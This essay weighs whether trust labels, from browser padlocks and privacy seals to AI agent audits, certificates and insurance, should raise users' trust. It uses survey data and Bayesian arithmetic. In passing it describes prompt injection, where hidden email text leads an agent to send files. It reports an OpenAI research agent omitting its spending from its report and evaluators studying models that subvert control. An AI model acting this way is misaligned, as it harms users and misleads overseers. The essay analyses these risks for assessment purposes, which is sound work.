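| Downloads started per 100 page visits | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Site information panel opened per 100 page visits | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The company name attracted clicks, some perhaps accidental, but its absence didn't make people noticeably more careful with forms or card details. One of the 20 most popular sites got fewer visits when its name disappeared.

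Chrome hid the names on genuine sites where nothing else looked wrong. People might have reacted if the address had also been odd. The data also can't show whether anyone typed a throwaway password. But the name was supposed to help people recognize fakes that had no other visible flaw.

In surveys, Thompson and colleagues also showed people login pages for PayPal or HSBC with the wrong country beside the company's name. No more than 8% of any group mentioned it. One person who noticed Mexico's code on PayPal's page wrote that "it seems legit". In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page whose address ended in tinyurl.com, and 85% identified the site as Google. Six redesigns of the address bar made no significant difference. These results are a good reason to let software check a site's identity, as 1Password does when it refuses to fill in a password on the wrong site.

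Users didn't lose much by ignoring the company name, because it was weak evidence of honesty. Certificate authorities checked that a business existed but didn't check how it behaved. One researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". Another registered a "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the well-known payments company and got a certificate in that name. Genuine names could also confuse people. The budgeting site mint.com, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc." Chrome moved the names out of the address bar later in 2019.

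### What people thought the padlock meant

More people noticed the padlock, but they read too much into it. It meant that the connection between the browser and the site was encrypted so that outsiders couldn't read or alter the data, which can be true of a thief's website too.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Only 11% gave a secure connection as the padlock's sole meaning. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections, such as a defence against phishing. Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, reported similar overconfidence in a separate survey. Of the 463 people who answered, 63% thought they knew what the padlock meant, but only 7% were right.

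The Chrome users also looked at a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. When the shop showed a padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order. That fell to 53% when a neutral settings icon replaced the padlock, and to 50% with no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock, those who misunderstood it were more likely to find the shop trustworthy (88% compared with 75%).

These effects are large compared with the tiny ones in the Chrome experiment, perhaps partly because the experiment left the padlock in place. But the survey also asked people to think about security, which shoppers rarely do, and von Zezschwitz and colleagues doubt that their numbers would hold in real browsing. They cite an older laboratory study in which every participant typed their password into a simulated bank site even after the padlock had disappeared.

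The padlock also became less informative as encryption spread. In 2013, 14% of the top million websites supported encryption. By 2023, over 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used it, and so did nearly all phishing sites, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). The padlock was still accurate about encryption, but if honest and dishonest sites are equally likely to have one, then by Bayes' rule seeing it shouldn't affect trust in the site's owner. The FBI had already advised people in 2019 not to trust a site "just because it has a lock icon" (quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*).

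Google replaced the padlock with a settings icon in September 2023 and kept its warning for unencrypted sites. That was sensible, because a warning on the few bad connections is more informative than a mark of approval on nearly everything. Thompson and colleagues had also recommended interrupting people with warnings rather than using symbols that people must remember to check. OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels are at least warnings, though OpenAI decides when to remove them.

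More detail doesn't necessarily fix the misunderstanding. Among people in the survey who had seen the settings icon and commented on the missing padlock, only 21% would have continued with the order. That rose to 78% after they saw the panel behind the icon, which described the connection as secure. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues treat this as useful reassurance, but a fraudulent shop with an encrypted connection would have the same panel, so nothing in it justified the extra trust.

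### Why dubious sites wanted privacy seals

A privacy seal was a badge that a website could display after an outside organisation had approved its practices. Microsoft and eBay displayed the best-known seal, which came from TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without a seal, using data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a separate email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

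Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without it. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the sellers with the most to hide are the most eager to take part. It begins with weak checks, since TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' reports about themselves, and some of its rules only repeated what the law or credit card companies already required. A dubious site could therefore pass almost as easily as an honest one.

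The seal could also be worth more to a dubious site than to a reputable one. Suppose it costs $8,000 a year, about TRUSTe's highest fee at the time. A famous shop that customers already trust might gain $5,000 from displaying it, while an unknown site offering "free" gifts in exchange for email addresses might gain $50,000. These gains are invented, but with numbers like these only the unknown site would buy the seal. One certified site did offer such gifts, and an email address given to it in a test received 485 emails a week.

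TRUSTe had little short-term reason to keep such sites out, because it earned a fee only when it approved a site. It also rarely removed them later. Edelman cites a count of two certificates revoked in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a site to change anything.

If visitors learned this, they would ignore the seal and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that people learn slowly, so later members could benefit from the reputation of earlier ones. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 3.4% of all 1,554 members in January 2006. This comparison is rough because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

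TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Its checks therefore had some effect, but if a group of applicants is untrustworthy, the sites left after a certifier rejects 12% of them can still be untrustworthy as a group.

A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor measured behaviour TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send someone hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users care about the junk mail, not the rules. That seems right for judging whether visitors should have trusted the seal, but the measure is a little unfair as a test of whether TRUSTe did what it promised. Sites that collect personal data might also be riskier and more interested in a privacy seal. But when Edelman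 compared only sites with downloads or email forms, the certified ones were still worse.

A competing seal from BBBOnLine involved a more detailed review, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. The sample is small, so even if BBBOnLine's members had been no better than other sites, there would have been about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer untrustworthy ones. The review also made the programme slow. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

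### Labels on home devices

Experiments with connected home devices are more encouraging. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 1,371 Americans to imagine buying a smart speaker or light bulb. Each person saw three labels, drawn from 33 statements about privacy or security, and rated how each changed the risk and their willingness to buy.

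Concrete promises about data reduced perceived risk the most. Compared with a statement that the device collected data to function, promises to share data with nobody and to keep no data in the cloud each multiplied the odds of a lower risk rating by about 51. A statement that both the company and outsiders audited the device's security multiplied the odds by only 2.7. About a quarter of the people who saw that statement wanted to know who the auditors were and what information they could access.

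When the label listed one month as the average time to fix a security flaw, 78% of people thought the device was riskier. A month is good practice, since an industry guideline allows that long for even the most severe flaws, but many people didn't know whether it was fast or slow, and most wanted fixes within days. A label listing an agent's attack success rate as 1% could easily cause the same confusion, because few users know how often attacks on other agents succeed.

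People don't always answer honestly about imaginary purchases, so Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, made the choices seem real by telling participants that their answers would determine a discount coupon for a $60 device. The device didn't exist, and the researchers paid everyone $10 instead. In the final stage, 50 people would on average pay about $38 more for a speaker with the most protective label than for an otherwise identical one with the least protective label.

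These 50 people had all correctly answered questions about what the labels meant. In the earlier stage, 60% of the definitions people gave for "no access control" were wrong. The phrase meant that the owner couldn't control who used the device, which is a serious weakness. Most of the people who got it wrong thought it meant that the manufacturer couldn't control the device, which they saw as a benefit.

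The final group would also pay about $23 more for a speaker whose label disclosed nothing than for one whose label disclosed bad practices. A manufacturer with bad practices therefore does better by not disclosing them. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) reports that Emami-Naeini recommended mandatory labels because companies could otherwise opt out. An AI company whose agent has a high attack success rate has the same reason not to publish it.

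Interest in security also varied by product. *Security Update Labels* (2019) found a pattern like the one in earlier research, where security mattered to people buying a home camera but not to those buying a smart toothbrush. This is reasonable and resembles the delegation rule, under which people should worry more when they have more to lose.

### When a label should raise trust

Edelman's analysis implies that a label should raise trust only if trustworthy products are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, and that the size of the increase depends on the ratio of those two chances. Suppose 90% of secure agents and 10% of insecure ones earn a label. Someone who initially thought an agent was equally likely to be secure or insecure should be 90% confident that it is secure after seeing the label. If 80% of insecure agents earn the label instead, that confidence should be only 53%.

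The label therefore has to be harder for insecure products to get than for secure ones. This would be the case if the agent had to withstand new attacks from outsiders its developer couldn't choose. A high fee wouldn't have this effect, since a bad company may be more willing to pay it than a good one.

A security label for an AI agent should also be specific. The label "Security audited" left people asking who had done the audit. An agent's label could instead state that outside attackers tried 500 randomly chosen email scenarios and never got the agent to send a file to a stranger. By the rule of three, that would put the share of vulnerable scenarios below about 0.6% for attackers of that skill.

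A specific claim can still go out of date, so a label on an agent should name the version tested and expire when the developer makes a major change. Someone also has to be willing to revoke the label when a serious flaw appears, and TRUSTe's record suggests that this job shouldn't go to a certifier that would lose income by revoking it.

Finally, users have to understand the label. Even an accurate label can be misunderstood, as the browser padlock was. Designers should test the wording by asking ordinary people what they think it promises. They should also show the label when the user is about to connect a mailbox or a bank account, since the company names displayed in Chrome had little effect on people who were busy doing something else.

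### Where the comparison with agents is weak

Adverse selection depends on sellers knowing something that buyers don't. A spammer knows that it sends spam, but an AI company may not know how its agent would fare against next month's attacks. The company does know its unpublished test results, so adverse selection can still occur. There are only a handful of major agent developers, so a review as slow as BBBOnLine's could cover them all. TRUSTe's experience is probably a better guide to the thousands of apps and extensions that connect to agents, many from developers few users have heard of.

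Another difference is that people glance at an address bar many times a day, but they choose an agent once and may leave it connected for months. Choosing an agent is more like buying a smart speaker, which is encouraging, because device labels did affect people's choices. But those experiments didn't test whether people who chose a well-labelled product would then give it more access than the label justified.

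An agent's security also depends on what the user lets it do. A padlock means the same thing on every website, but a security label based on how well an agent resisted attacks on shopping sites is weak evidence of how it would handle a stranger's email in an inbox that contains tax documents.

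## Audits, certificates and assurance levels for AI agents

Most AI agents come with no public evidence that an outsider has checked them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The developers of 25 had published no results from their own safety tests. The index found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and could document such tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. By comparison, nine of the agents had published capability scores.

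Only four agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model covers little of the software and permissions around that model. Perplexity's Comet had the highest autonomy rating in the index and was one of the more powerful agents in the University of Washington's tests, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside test of it.

The index was compiled from documents, without any testing, so a gap in it may only mean that a company kept its results private. HubSpot, for instance, hired a firm to try to break into its agent platform but didn't publish the method or the findings. The index is also a year old and predates dots.

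Most of the 30 agents had some documented compliance with a business standard such as SOC 2. These standards mainly cover how a company protects data on its own systems, so an agent from a fully compliant company can still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for outside checks. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. The plan covers "frontier" systems, those no more than a year behind the best, and grades audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more, take less on trust and can be more confident in their conclusions.

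At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system. They can query several versions of it, switch some of its safety filters on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. They run their own private tests and do some red teaming, which is enough to find glaring problems. But they take the company's statements largely at face value, so they can't rule out deliberate deception.

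An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. The auditors can remove every safeguard, see samples of the training and testing logs, read records of past incidents and interview staff across the company. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This lets them catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did, so they could miss a careful fraud.

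At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and may examine anything, including the inner workings of every model and internal messages about safety. They watch major decisions as the company makes them and track its computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing capacity. Most concealment would fail, though a company might still hide something by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

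AAL-4 uses methods from arms control. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test samples of the hardware to destruction and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They should be able to detect deliberate deception by a rich and determined company, even one that hides only a fairly small training run. The company might still evade detection with a technique that nobody designing the inspections had thought of.

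| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain and that the last two dates depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

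The levels measure confidence in the auditors' conclusion, not safety, so a high level could accompany a finding that the safeguards are very poor. But Brundage and colleagues expect most published findings to be favourable, because companies will have a chance to fix problems before publication.

### A certificate for agents

AIUC-1, a narrower scheme already in use, is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance for them. It has 50 requirements and is modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's credit ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). BSI, one of the organisations that offer the certificate, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that the process combines adversarial testing with a structured audit and covers privacy, security, safety, reliability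 and harm to society. An independent auditor then weighs the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

The tests can be extensive. AI Era's *AIUC-1* quotes the software company UiPath as citing more than 2,000 risk scenarios in its certification, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, went through more than 5,000 simulations. Those 5,000 covered reliability and other subjects as well as security, so the total can't be used to set an upper limit on the share of hijacking scenarios in which an agent is vulnerable. If all 5,000 had been randomly sampled email attacks and every attack had failed, the rule of three would put that share below 0.06% for such attacks. Companies can also meet some of the safety and social-harm requirements with documents alone.

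AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Certified companies have an audit each year and repeat the technical tests each quarter. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a careful buyer would ask for the latest quarterly results and ask which model version and tools the auditors examined.

The company seeking the certificate pays for it. The Trust Builders, a consultancy that prepares applicants, charges a retainer on top of the outside auditor's fee. It says the process takes about 90 days, or four to six months for larger programmes, and that it has preferred audit firms in several regions. This is convenient for applicants, but an audit firm that depends on a consultancy for referrals has a reason to avoid failing the consultancy's clients.

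Holders of the certificate include UiPath, ElevenLabs and Fin, a customer-service agent. All three sell to businesses. The certificate may help a bank choose a voice agent for its phone line, but people wouldn't use these agents to sort their own email.

### Where outside checking stands in late 2026

Anthropic has probably given outsiders deeper access than any other AI company has publicly given. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*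 (2026) notes.

That power mattered within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know that it exists and that they have to take METR's word for what it supports.

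OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
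- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce also acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that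 the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

The American government has added a deadline for hiring auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the first one by signing a contract on the day of the deadline.

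Very little of this work concerns agents that handle email. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". METR's report concerns the pace of AI research, and the White House commitments concern company controls. These subjects are important, and some bear on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but none of this work requires an assessor to test a consumer product with malicious emails.

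A model that hides its actions from its developer could also hide them from its user, as when an OpenAI research agent left its spending out of its report. Apollo's findings may indirectly help users judge how far to believe a dot's account of its own work, but they won't show whether a stranger can get the dot to send the tax papers.

### How far a certificate should move belief

Now suppose that auditors did test agents for exactly that. If a user starts from even odds that an agent is secure, Bayes' rule gives

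confidence after a pass = s ÷ (s + i)

where s is the share of secure agents that pass and i is the share of insecure agents that pass. The next table assumes that 95% of secure agents pass. It also includes a more sceptical user, who starts out thinking there is only a 20% chance that the agent is secure. All the figures are invented.

| Insecure agents that pass | Confidence from even odds | Confidence from 20% |
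|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 83% |

If a check is easy to pass, a sceptic will still think that an agent that passed it is probably insecure. Certifiers rarely disclose how many insecure agents they pass.

An "auditor of auditors" could measure that share. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create one, similar to the American board that oversees financial auditors. It could secretly submit agents with known weaknesses and count how many earn a certificate. If 40 out of 100 did, buyers could estimate that an agent with similar weaknesses has about a 40% chance of being certified.

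Failures are informative even when the check is easy to pass. With the figures in the first row, 5% of secure agents fail and 60% of insecure ones do, so a failure should lower confidence that an agent is secure from 50% to about 8%. A company has a strong incentive not to disclose a failure, and a list of only successful applicants omits the auditors' most useful findings.

Secrecy also lets a company try several auditors and disclose only a pass. Suppose each auditor passes 5% of insecure agents and their mistakes are independent. If a company secretly tries ten auditors, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass an insecure agent. The strict check is then about as weak as the easy one, and a pass should raise confidence to only 71%.

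A second certificate adds little confidence if both auditors use the same collection of attacks, because an agent that is insecure against some other attack would pass both times. Starting from even odds that the agent is secure, one pass on the easy check raises confidence to about 70%. A second, independent pass would raise it to 85%, but a second pass against the same attacks should leave it near 70%.

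### What happens after an update

An audit is evidence about the version that the auditors examined. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each major update has an 80% chance of leaving an agent's security as it was and a 20% chance of changing it so much that the user is back to even odds. After n updates,

confidence = 50% + (confidence after the audit − 50%) × 0.8ⁿ

Confidence in an agent that passed the strict check would fall from 95% to 86% after one update and to 68% after four. At that point, a user should have slightly more confidence in an agent that has just passed the easy check.

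The agent hasn't necessarily become less secure. Newer models have mostly been harder to hijack, so perhaps the user should move back towards better than even odds. But by then they would be relying on the developer's general record, and less and less on the audit.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers use the product, and that it lapse automatically when any of these changes in a way that matters. There is no agreement on which changes matter. OpenAI adjusts some of its monitors rapidly in response to new attacks. Cancelling the certificate each time would discourage the company from making fixes, but exempting small changes could leave a certificate in force after one of them introduced a vulnerability.

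AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a reasonable compromise for a product that changes slowly, but an agent whose model is replaced just after a test could go unchecked for nearly three months. Audits of deterministic limits should stay valid longer, because their findings hold until someone edits the software that enforces those limits, even if the model changes.

### Whether trust should rise with the level

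An AAL-3 audit should earn more trust than an AAL-1 audit for the particular claim that the auditors checked. But the levels differ mainly in how well they protect against a company that misleads its auditors. A user who gives an agent access to a mailbox also has to worry about strangers who attack the agent in ways that neither the company nor the auditors thought of.

How much the assurance level matters depends on why insecure agents pass. The easy check is passed by 40% of insecure agents. If 35 of those 40 percentage points came from weak test attacks and 5 from companies deceiving the auditors, ruling out deception entirely would lower insecure agents' pass rate to 35% and raise the confidence justified by a pass from 70% to 73%. If deception accounted for 35 points instead, ruling it out would raise that confidence to 95%.

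In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded with safeguards on. AAL-2 auditors could repeat a sample of the scenarios and confirm that customers get the version Anthropic tested. This would be useful because readers currently have to rely on Anthropic's own account. But confirming the result wouldn't make the test larger or its attackers more skilled.

At the higher levels, the audit also covers the whole company rather than one system. Brundage and colleagues have good reason to propose this, because a company can cause harm with a model it never releases. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk, including errors that harm users and theft of user data, so a mailbox could be in scope. But if an AAL-4 audit concluded that a company has no secret training runs, that would not give someone with tax papers in their inbox a reason to connect an agent to it. A modest AAL-1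 test of whether hidden text in emails can make that agent send files would be much more useful to them.

Trust should rise with the assurance level only for the property the auditors checked, in the version and under the conditions they tested. For example, an audit of a dot that asks before opening each new site is weak evidence about the same dot with "Always allow" switched on.

### False comfort, payment and cost

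One objection to certificates is that people will read too much into them, as they did with the browser padlock. This could leave users worse off even if the certificate is accurate. Suppose a certified agent is half as likely as other agents to fall for an attack, but its owner trusts the certificate and connects accounts worth ten times as much. The owner's expected loss from attacks is then five times what it was.

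Brundage and colleagues propose a standard report that sets out the scope, the assurance level and the reasoning. This should work for a company's security team, but most other people won't read the report. For them, it would probably be better to tie the certificate to a limited permission. For example, an agent certified for reading email could be allowed to read email but not send it.

The second objection is that whoever pays the auditor will influence the result. TRUSTe is the obvious example, and AIUC-1 applicants pay their auditors too. Brundage and colleagues agree that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They don't think making the fee independent of the outcome is enough, since an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone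 other than the audited company.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the company it evaluates. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's permission to see anything, and it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in 2027. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

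The field is also small, and the same names keep appearing. The Decoder lists AIUC among AVERI's funders. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two contributors from AIUC and others from METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which stand to gain if companies buy more audits. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, is an investor in AIUC, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. ElevenLabs contributed to the technical standard that it then passed. None of this shows that anyone distorted a result, and there may be few qualified people without such ties. Still, these ties are a good reason to insist on public disclosure and on tests that others can repeat.

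Cost is the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI can easily afford an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000. The same audit would cost 5 to 10 cents per user for a browser extension with six million users, but at least $30 per user for one with 10,000, which would probably make the product unviable. If buyers came to expect such audits, large companies would gain an advantage unrelated to security.

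Small developers could share some of the expense of audits, because almost all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An audit of the model could serve everyone who builds on it, and each developer would pay only for a check of their own software and permissions. The finished product would still need testing, as the leaks from a Claude model inside Comet showed. A small developer may do better to build an agent that is cheap to check, such as one that can read one mailbox and can't send anything out.

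### Insurance as a check

AIUC replies to several of these objections that an insurer has money at stake. TRUSTe kept its fee when a site it had approved turned out to be a spammer, whereas an insurer that approves an insecure agent has to pay the claims. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist said insurance had led to independent safety testing before, citing laboratories that tested electrical appliances and insurers that set crash-test standards for cars.

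AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs, announced in February 2026, covers financial losses caused by hallucinations (false statements by a model) and losses from leaked data. The policy protects ElevenLabs' business, though the risks it covers are close to what a mailbox owner fears. A person whose data leaked would benefit only if they could show what had happened and make the company pay, and the research on hijacked agents suggests that most victims wouldn't notice.

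AIUC writes the standard and gains from issuing more certificates, but much of the loss may fall on the traditional insurers that back the policy. Those insurers have a strong interest in strict tests, but they need the expertise to tell whether the tests are strict. They also have hardly any public record of losses from hijacked agents to use in setting prices, whereas car insurers could learn from millions of crashes.

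Unlike cars, agents also tend to fail together. An insurer with 100 clients whose agents all run on the same model could face 100 claims from a single new attack. It might respond by demanding better security, but it might just as easily cap the payout or exclude prompt injection from the policy, which would protect the insurer without making the agents more secure.

The terms of the insurance could therefore be more informative than the certificate, since all certified agents carry the same badge. If one developer pays $10,000 a year for $1 million of cover and another pays $50,000 for the same cover, insurers, who have money at risk, probably think the second agent is more dangerous. Developers who want users to rely on their insurance could publish its price, limit and exclusions beside the badge.
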